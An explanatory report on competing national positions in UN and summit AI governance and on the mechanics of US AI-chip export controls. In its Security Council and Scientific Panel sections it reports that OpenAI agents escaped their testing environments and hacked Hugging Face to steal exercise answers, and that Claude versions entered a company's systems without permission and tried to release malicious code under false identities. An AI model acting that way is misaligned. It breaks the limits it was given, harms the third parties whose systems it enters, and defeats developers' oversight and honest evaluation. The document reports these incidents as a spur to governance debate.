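# Competing National Positions in Multilateral AI Governance and the Politics of Chip Export Controls

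## What the UN can decide about AI, and what an export control is

Governments disagree about who, if anyone, should make international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and about who may buy the specialised chips that advanced AI systems run on. Both disputes came up in New York on 23 September 2026, when the UN Security Council discussed the risks of the most capable AI systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead urged states to make the UN the main channel for governing AI and to settle soon on a widely agreed global framework, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), the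 Chinese state news agency's account of the speech.

Both speeches addressed access to AI. Fu said that every country has the right to choose its own AI products and services, and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he complained of unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". Kratsios said that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI. Neither speech changed any state's legal duties, and whether anything else at the UN could do so depends on the kind of text governments adopt there.

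### Resolutions, treaties and declarations

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Only Security Council resolutions can be legally binding, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for students who stage model conferences. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists a few exceptions: the Assembly binds members when it approves the regular budget, elects states to certain UN bodies, or admits, suspends or expels a member. None of these powers would let it impose a safety test on an AI company.

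The UN General Assembly can, however, create institutions. In August 2025 it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all member states. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, which took many months, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Assembly cannot oblige governments to act on the panel's findings or the delegates' discussions.

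The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the Charter, every UN member must carry out the Council's decisions. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. One precedent for chip controls is *Resolution 1540* (2004), in which the Council required all states to set up domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These include national export controls, checks on re-export and end users, and penalties for violations. Either the United States or China could veto a similar order for AI.

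Most of what happens in the Council's chamber is much weaker than that. The September 2026 session was a briefing, a non-binding meeting where invited speakers and ministers gave their views. Members can also issue statements in their own names. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece published one on AI and international security, which did not commit the other eleven members to anything. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes it as recognising both the promise of the technology and the risks of its irresponsible use.

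A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that join it. To join, a state must usually sign the text and then ratify it under its own constitution. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The weakness of a treaty is that a state whose companies build the most powerful AI systems can stay out.

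Summit declarations create no legal duties. The governments at a summit agree on a text, and each decides whether to sign it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration and the United States declined, but neither choice had legal consequences.

Diplomats spend months on the wording of texts that bind nobody, partly because the wording gets reused. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, another chapter of the student guide, explains that many Assembly resolutions repeat earlier ones with only a few changes. A phrase that a government lets through this year will probably reappear in next year's draft, when it will be harder to remove than it would have been to keep out.

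### Consensus and recorded votes

Any effect an Assembly resolution has comes through persuasion, so its sponsors want as many governments behind it as possible. This is why the Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus, which in UN usage means only that it adopts them without a vote. Consensus does not require unanimity, because a state that dislikes several paragraphs can still let the text pass and then explain its reservations for the record. But a single state can prevent consensus by asking for a vote, even if the other 192 accept the text.

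In a recorded vote, the UN publishes how each state voted. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, but resolutions on a few subjects, including international peace and security and the budget, need two thirds.

The choice between the two procedures shapes the bargaining. Under consensus, each delegation has something close to a veto, which it can trade for changes to the text. The United Nations guide also suggests that powerful countries may like consensus because in a vote they count for no more than the smallest and poorest member. But in the Assembly, unlike in some other bodies, the sponsors can always fall back on a vote, so a delegation that holds out too long may lose both the vote and the concessions it had already won. Sometimes a government wants a vote to show how isolated an opponent is, or how firmly the government itself opposes the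 majority.

Consensus at the UN is weak evidence that states agree. The AI resolution of August 2025 passed without a vote, but the following month, the day before the Global Dialogue's launch, the United States told the Security Council that it rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS calls the resolution a "minimum common denominator" that left the substantive disagreements unresolved.

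### Forums for governments and forums with companies in them

In a multilateral forum, such as the Assembly or the Council, governments decide. A multi-stakeholder forum also admits companies, researchers and civil society groups. Much of the argument is about whether these participants may only speak or may also help draft the text.

Russia holds the strictest position. Its deputy ambassador told the Council in September 2026 that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that dialogue between states must be inclusive, based on consensus and intergovernmental, according to the Xinhua dispatch *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). There is also a reasonable argument for governments-only talks that is unrelated to Russia. A country with no large AI company has the same vote in the Assembly as the United States, but when companies join the talks, most of them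 are American firms that already control the technology. CSIS observes that the prominence of these firms unsettles some governments in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

The opposing argument is that the companies know what their systems can do, often before any government does, so rules written without them may miss the problem. Many Western governments also argue that experts should be independent of states. In the negotiations over the Scientific Panel, they favoured a process based on merit, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape it. Even the Council, a purely intergovernmental body, invited the heads of three AI companies to brief it in September 2026. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that one of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, said the most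 important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He was conceding the authority to governments and leaving the companies as advisers, which is probably the largest role most states would accept for them.

In practice the categories overlap. China insists on the UN as the main channel but did not object to non-state participants. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, praised the new UN bodies at the launch of the Global Dialogue, which the organisers had titled a "multi-stakeholder informal meeting". Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch, but the US government stayed away. National preferences also do not follow the usual alliances. France, an American ally, asked states at the September 2026 Council session to write common rules within the UN, which is closer to Beijing's position than to Washington's.

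### How an export control works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology out of a country or passes them on abroad. Governments apply these laws to weapons and to dual-use items, which are designed for civilian purposes but also have military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the dual-use rules.

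A firm works through four questions before it ships servers full of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, to a data centre abroad.

1. Is the item on the control list? The list describes goods by their technical characteristics, so a fast chip may fall under it while a slower one from the same maker does not.
2. Where is the item going? The same chip may travel freely to one country and need a licence for another.
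3. Who will use it, and for what? A buyer in an unrestricted country may belong to a company from a restricted one. In May 2026 the US government issued guidance on how its licensing rules apply to exactly this case, Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, as the political scientist Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, notes.
4. If the answers show that the sale needs a licence, will the government grant one? It can approve the application, attach conditions or refuse.

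The duty continues after the first export. A buyer who wants to resell the servers in a third country may again need permission from the government of the country that first exported them.

A June 2026 background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions. Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and aim to stop weapons from spreading, whereas sanctions single out a state or a buyer in order to change its behaviour. American chip controls fit neither description well. They single out China, as sanctions would, but their stated purposes are to keep US technology out of China's military and to preserve an American lead, and no particular change in China's conduct would end them. SIPRI finds that the distinction is blurring further under the Trump administration, which has used export controls as bargaining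 tools in trade talks.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and controls imposed alone

Supplier states have long tried to agree on what to control, because a buyer refused by one country can otherwise go to another. They coordinate through four groups. One covers nuclear goods, another chemical and biological goods, and a third missiles. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was set up in 1996 and covers conventional arms and related dual-use items, including computer chips. It is an informal group whose members agree on control lists and guidelines by consensus, and each member then writes them into its own law. The European Union bases its common export rules on the lists of all four groups, and many non-members also follow them.

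National governments therefore make all licensing decisions. A control is unilateral when a government chooses the items and targets without agreement in one of the multilateral export control groups. Since 2018, the United States has imposed a widening set of unilateral restrictions on advanced chips for China, and under President Biden these often went beyond the groups' agreed lists. China has imposed unilateral controls on critical minerals and the technology for processing them since 2023. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but its application to join the Wassenaar Arrangement stalled because members doubted its record on preventing the spread of weapons.

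Governments that act alone make the serious argument that Wassenaar no longer updates its lists properly. Russia, a member, has been vetoing new entries, and the group has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Even without a veto, agreement is slow and chips change quickly, so a control might be useless by the time members agreed on it.

SIPRI replies that unilateral controls aimed at particular states, or simply at economic advantage, invite retaliation and damage the trust that any common control depends on. It also points out that the group is still useful. Members discussed semiconductors, quantum computers and 3D-printing technologies there, failed to get them onto the common list, and then adopted controls nationally or through the EU. This suggests that the choice is less stark than either side claims, because like-minded states can coordinate their national laws despite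 a Russian veto. But that coordination requires the United States, as the largest supplier, to take part, and in March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

### The chip supply chain

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. An American company, most often Nvidia, designs the chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, using ASML's Dutch-made machines to print circuits onto silicon and other equipment from Japanese and American suppliers. South Korean firms, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-speed memory that sits beside the processor.

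This spread gives the US government influence over sales outside the United States. Part of that influence is legal, because the US claims authority over certain foreign-made products that depend on American designs, software and tools. A chip factory in Taiwan that ignored US rules would risk losing the American inputs it needs. The rest of the influence comes from diplomacy. In 2023, after a surge in sales of chipmaking equipment to China, the US persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key Japanese machines. Some Japanese officials and executives feared that China would retaliate and that Japanese firms would lose customers there.

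The United States also depends on its allies. Park argues that it cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory chips and manufacturing equipment, and that it will have to offset the uneven costs they bear if it wants them to keep cooperating. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore have some bargaining power in Washington, far more than governments of countries that only buy chips.

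### Where the two disputes meet

Beijing openly links the rules for technology to access to it. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu Cong told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that all countries have a right to use technology for peaceful purposes, and he objected to "erecting technological barriers". In the same speech, he asked states to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology. He was offering developing countries a say in the rules along with an end to the restrictions.

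In June 2026 Washington hosted a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition for securing supplies of chips, AI and minerals. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global framework for AI at the summit and proposed partnerships among free-market economies. A country that accepts this offer gets its technology through its relationship with the United States and American companies.

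Many governments want both a say in the rules for AI and a supply of chips. Each has an equal vote in the General Assembly, but no Assembly resolution can oblige the United States to license a chip sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes that decision under American law, and the outcome depends on the country the chips would go to.

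## How the UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the AI summits work

The UN's two new AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, go back to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that member states adopted in New York on 22 September 2024. The states agreed to establish a panel "with balanced geographic representation" to assess the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI, and to start a dialogue on governing it, according to *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a page from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. A group of advisers to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already recommended a panel, as Minkara notes for the UN's information centre in Washington.

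The Compact left open practical questions such as who would choose the experts and whether either body could deal with military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the fourth revision of the draft, limited both bodies to non-military uses. The UN addresses military AI separately. It set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, and in December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirming that international law applies fully to military AI.

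On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the final text on the panel and the Dialogue as resolution A/RES/79/325. The main blocs stressed different parts of it, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Its delegate said the group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had compromised on its core demands, notably robust capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the EU's consistent priorities had been the panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments.

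Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and write an annual report, which they present at the Dialogue. The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York and meets alongside existing UN conferences (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### Choosing the 40 experts

The UN's open call drew more than 2,600 candidates. The ITU, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed them, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres announced his proposed members on 4 February 2026, including two from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They later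 chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States had asked for the recorded vote. The Assembly often fills UN posts without a vote, and it appointed two members of a UN inspection unit that way the same afternoon.

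By those figures, 72 of the 193 members did not vote. The result is therefore better evidence that few governments would openly side with Washington than that many care about the panel. The American delegate objected mainly to the two bodies themselves, which she called an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, an expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped run a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against that person alone, and it abstained.

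### The dispute over the panel's independence

Ukraine's complaint was about one man, but other panel members may have conflicts of interest too. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent a government or an employer, but they need not give up their jobs. A panel that recruits partly from companies and governments will include people whose employers have a stake in its findings. The resolution's main safeguard is requiring members to disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*.

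Some of the panel's supporters had the same worry. At the February vote, the British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In July 2026, a week after the panel's preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors declared in the title of an article for the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the report "does not establish its independence". This charge is narrower than a claim that a government or a company controls the panel. It leaves the panel to prove its independence, which seems fair because the panel's only power is its credibility.

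The panel's defenders can cite its selection process, in which UN agencies screened the candidates and the Secretary-General drew up the list. But the panel's publications are better evidence of its independence. In its preliminary report, the panel linked chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health harms and stressed how concentrated AI development is in the United States and China. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel described in September 2026 how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A panel that took orders from large AI companies would hardly have published that. Outsiders still cannot tell from the published findings what the members left out or toned down, so the British request for written procedures matters.

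The co-chairs also protect the panel by making no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports their argument that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. This position is awkward because the panel also warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That warning is an argument for acting early, but the panel leaves it to governments to say what the action should be. The co-chairs' caution is still understandable, since the United States opposed the panel's creation and the Group of 77 wants it to serve development. Any recommendations would probably have drawn attention away from the findings. The panel is planning a short brief on which governance instruments work, which may be as close as it can safely come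 to giving advice.

### The Geneva session

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. From January, they had consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions.

Governments were the only group in the consultation to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). One likely reason is that most countries build no advanced AI and have little of the computing power needed to use it, so their governments see being left out as the more pressing danger. Researchers and campaigners who write to a UN consultation on AI are also more likely to worry already about the technology. Participation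 was voluntary, so the ranking does not measure world opinion.

The two priorities also conflict less than the ranking suggests. The Scientific Panel counts the ability to govern AI as part of the divide between countries, along with infrastructure and talent. A government without trained evaluators cannot check whether a system is safe, so training them would serve both aims. The priorities conflict more over money and attention, because money spent on data centres in poor countries cannot also fund tests of the most powerful models in rich ones.

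The ITU also reported a consensus that the process should continue, citing more than 500 submissions that asked for this. That is about a third of the total, so "consensus" overstates the support shown, although the other submissions may not have raised the question.

The meeting itself had a plenary session on each of four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- the divide between countries that have AI and those that lack it
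- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight.

Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system of governance. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The European Commission's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline, much as the EU had done a year earlier. The United States had stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025 and voted against the panel in February. This time it took part, but it sent only a senior adviser from the White House science office to a meeting with dozens of ministers. The adviser spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth.

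Sources give different attendance figures. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, an article from a project that supports civil society in digital policy, gives more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. CADE's figures are probably more reliable because they accompany its report on the co-chairs' own summary. If they are right, at least 30 member states sent no delegation, so it is wrong to claim that all 193 sat at one table, though all were invited.

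### The co-chairs' summary

The session's written result is a co-chairs' summary, the usual product of a UN meeting that does not negotiate a text. The two chairs write it on their own responsibility, recording what they heard and where they think views converged. Governments do not vote on the summary or sign it. This avoids the bargaining over wording that slows down a resolution, and no single delegation can block a sentence. But a government can also ignore any line in the summary or deny that it ever agreed to it.

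The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that López and Tammsaar recorded. First, AI holds promise for development if countries gain the capacity to use it, not just access to it. Second, divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential. Third, human rights, particularly the protection of children, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

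Two of the four areas are largely about capacity, the governments' first choice. None is about testing advanced AI systems or keeping them under control, even though safety had its own plenary and most of the non-governmental groups had ranked it first. The chairs were describing where they saw agreement, so these topics may be missing because governments still disagree about safety. The governments' priorities may also have carried more weight because so many governments were present.

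### A mandate for one more session

The second session will take place in New York in May 2027. After that the Dialogue has no mandate, although its supporters often describe it as a recurring event. Participants in a discussion that Brookings co-hosted in July 2026 pointed out that the panel has three years, while the forum that is supposed to discuss its reports may have only one meeting left. Some also found the Geneva discussion abstract and thought the way forward was unclear, given the coming change of leadership at the UN and the poor relations between major powers.

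The Dialogue's defenders have reasonable grounds for thinking it could survive. The New York session will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, where governments could extend the mandate. The UN also tends to keep such forums once they exist. For example, the World Summit on the Information Society took place in two stages in 2003 and 2005, and the yearly forum that grew out of it is still running. The Assembly reaffirmed that forum's role by consensus in December 2025.

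Even if the Dialogue survives, a more serious criticism remains: it negotiates no binding text and so cannot restrain anyone. Its supporters reply that this is what makes wide attendance possible. They argue that a meeting with the power to draft a treaty would have been much harder to create, and that the United States might not have sent even an adviser. Several participants in the Brookings discussion also thought the Geneva meeting had given governments in the Global South their first real opportunity to shape the direction of AI governance. Both sides have a point. They disagree about whether talks of this kind lead to rules later, and one session is too little to judge by.

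### The Security Council meetings of 2025 and 2026

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can in principle make decisions that bind every member state. Britain initiated the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States initiated the second in December 2024. The Council's presidency rotates every month, and the country that holds it can choose a subject to highlight, which is how the meetings of September 2025 and September 2026 came about.

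South Korea held the Council's presidency in September 2025. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on AI that began on 24 September and ran over three days. Many states from outside the Council took part. Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, briefed the members. The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* reports speeches on a wide range of subjects. Guterres called for a legally binding ban, by 2026, on weapons that kill without human control. Choi argued for smaller AI systems that learn from less data, so that more countries could build them. Pakistan's defence minister described the use of autonomous munitions in his country's recent conflict with India.

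The Security Council's September 2025 debate on AI produced no decision. Security Council Report's *Status Update since our September Forecast* (2025), a record of the Council's work that month, lists new resolutions on Sudan and on missing Kuwaitis and two failed drafts on Iran, but only the debate under AI.

The 2026 meeting had a narrower subject. France held the presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called a briefing for 23 September after AI systems had escaped their developers' control that summer. He gave his reasons a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), an article in Le Grand Continent. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got past the barriers meant to cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. In a second series of cases, versions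 of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot wrote that governments would be naive to think they knew of every such incident.

It was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio briefed again, this time with three company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Delangue suggested making companies share the full records of what their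 AI agents did, and he warned against frightening people with science-fiction imagery.

The four briefers largely agreed that AI incidents should be reported. Bengio wanted a shared mechanism for this, Altman wanted a fast and accurate one, and Amodei wanted a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue called for stronger global disclosure standards. These were modest requests compared with a ban or a licensing system, and the four included the heads of two companies whose own models had caused the incidents. The Council did not act on these requests or the briefers' other proposals. Barrot called the meeting the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible.

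The record so far gives little support for that confidence. *Aware but Unwired*, a separate paper from the Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council has debated AI repeatedly but has no regular access to technical experts on it. The Council also has not worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace, the finding that would open the way to binding measures. The permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated committee. Some Council members doubt that AI belongs there and prefer the General Assembly, and Russia in particular has worried about pre-empting talks under way elsewhere. The paper therefore recommends modest changes, such as regular briefings and attention to AI in the Council's work on particular conflicts.

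The paper also defends the debates on the grounds that when states repeat a principle often enough, such as "meaningful human control" over weapons, they can help turn it into customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. This usually takes years and depends on what states do as well as what they say. A state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it.

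### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The series belongs to no organisation, so each host government chooses the theme and decides whom to invite, including companies. These summits are easy to confuse with the AI for Good Global Summit, which the ITU organises in Geneva and held straight after the Global Dialogue in July 2026.

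France hosted the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the European Union, signed a declaration calling for inclusive, open, safe and sustainable AI and warning against market concentration. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for different reasons. The US government feared too much regulation, while the British government said the text was not clear enough in practice about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

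India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including both the United States and China, as well as Britain. The declaration focused on spreading AI's benefits. Its main initiatives, including a charter on wider access to the basic resources for building AI, were explicitly voluntary.

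The longer list of signatories probably reflects a text that had become easier to sign, rather than progress towards agreement. The declaration asked governments to do very little, and wider use of AI suited both the United States, which wants to sell the technology, and developing countries that want to obtain it. The American government endorsed the New Delhi declaration less than two weeks after voting against the UN's Scientific Panel. It was evidently willing to accept common language on AI from a voluntary summit, but not a standing UN body to assess the technology.

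Continuity is also a problem for the AI summits, because each host brings its own agenda and nobody is responsible for checking what became of the last declaration. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, has a more settled routine but a similar problem. In May 2026 it updated the Hiroshima AI Process, the system through which companies report on their AI safety practices. A month later its leaders met at Évian in France and had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. The leaders adopted nine declarations, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the reporting system.

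## How US controls on AI chips work

US controls on AI chips bind companies, unlike the UN and summit texts. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the chip controls every year since 2022. A new rule can take effect the day it is published, because US law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public first.

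### Rating a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). The exporter takes the number of operations a chip can theoretically perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the bit length of those operations, which is the number of binary digits in each value the chip works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. BIS excludes the faster speeds that chipmakers advertise but that chips reach only by skipping zeros in the data.

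A second measure relates this score to the chip's size:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, according to Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's client alert. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 2023, set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

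| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Milder | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Milder | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip is on the control list if it meets the criteria in any one row. For some chips in the milder category, exporters could notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, are in neither category if their TPP is below 4,800.

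Nvidia lists the standard data-centre version of its H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the main threshold. The chip's area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, or 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its chip area is the same as the H100's, so its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP is listed. The H20 therefore does not meet the criteria in any of the four rows.

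By this measure the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's power, but TPP does not account for memory. The H20 reads from memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3,350. How quickly a trained AI model answers questions often depends on how fast the chip can read the model from memory, so the H20 was better at this work than its TPP suggested.

### From the rating to a licence

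Suppose that in December 2026 an American distributor wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia. The chips are on the control list, so the distributor next checks the destination.

The EAR sort countries into Country Groups by how freely exporters may send controlled items there. Three groups matter most for AI chips. D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns. D:4 covers countries that raise missile-technology concerns, including several Gulf states, though the United Arab Emirates got its own rule in July 2026. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS treats Macau as if it were in D:5.

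Malaysia is in none of these groups, but the sale still needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of chips reaching restricted buyers higher than normal in these countries. If the Malaysian data centre belonged to an American company, the distributor would not need a licence, provided it met certain reporting requirements.

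The distributor must also find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese for this purpose. The regulations already contained this test before the May 2026 guidance on such companies. Officials apply a presumption of denial to these buyers, which means they refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption.

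Chinese customers can also rent computing power over the internet from a Malaysian-owned data centre. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is about 758 H100s, so renting all 1,000 to a Chinese company would exceed that threshold. Sites networked to work as one count as a single data centre. The requirement applies worldwide, including in countries to which the distributor could otherwise ship freely. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

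BIS then reviews the application with other government departments. For a data centre that rents to Chinese companies, they decide case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. A Chinese company would therefore have a better chance of renting H100s in Malaysia than of owning them there. It could also have a better chance of owning them in China than in Malaysia, because a January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of some chips shipped from the United States to China.

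### Chips made outside the United States

US authority over chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere abroad rests on the foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a product made abroad can fall under the EAR in either of two ways:

- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- It comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of such technology or software, or that has a major component which is.

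An H100 made in Taiwan with American software and tools can meet these conditions, in which case it falls under US law even if it is shipped directly from Taiwan to the buyer. The exporter must still check whether the chip needs a licence, because many products that fall under the EAR do not.

The rule also covers chips designed by Chinese companies and manufactured abroad. A factory may not know what such a chip is for, so BIS tells it to presume that an advanced chip from a designer without approved status is a restricted data-centre chip. The factory can overcome that presumption with evidence, but the November 2026 rule reduced the ways to do so when the designer is from certain countries.

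Foreign governments have reason to dislike this reach, because a Taiwanese or South Korean firm can break US law through a sale that involves no American, and its own government has no say in the rule. Washington argues that without the rule, a Chinese company could have an Asian factory make the same chip that Nvidia is barred from selling it. This argument is strongest for AI chips and weaker for chipmaking machines, where the Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls and the US rule pushes them to go further than they chose to.

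### The rules of 2022 to 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also covered chipmaking equipment and computers containing the chips. The bureau said it was concerned that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, design weapons and monitor its population.

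The 2022 rule applied to chips with both high computing power and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links and almost the same computing power. The October 2023 rule therefore dropped the link-speed test, as the National Law Review reported, and introduced the thresholds above. It also widened the licence requirement beyond China to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, because chips could reach Chinese buyers through those countries.

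The next large change, in December 2024, targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted more manufacturing equipment and the high-speed memory used with AI processors. It also created new foreign direct product rules that could extend the restrictions to equipment and memory made outside the United States.

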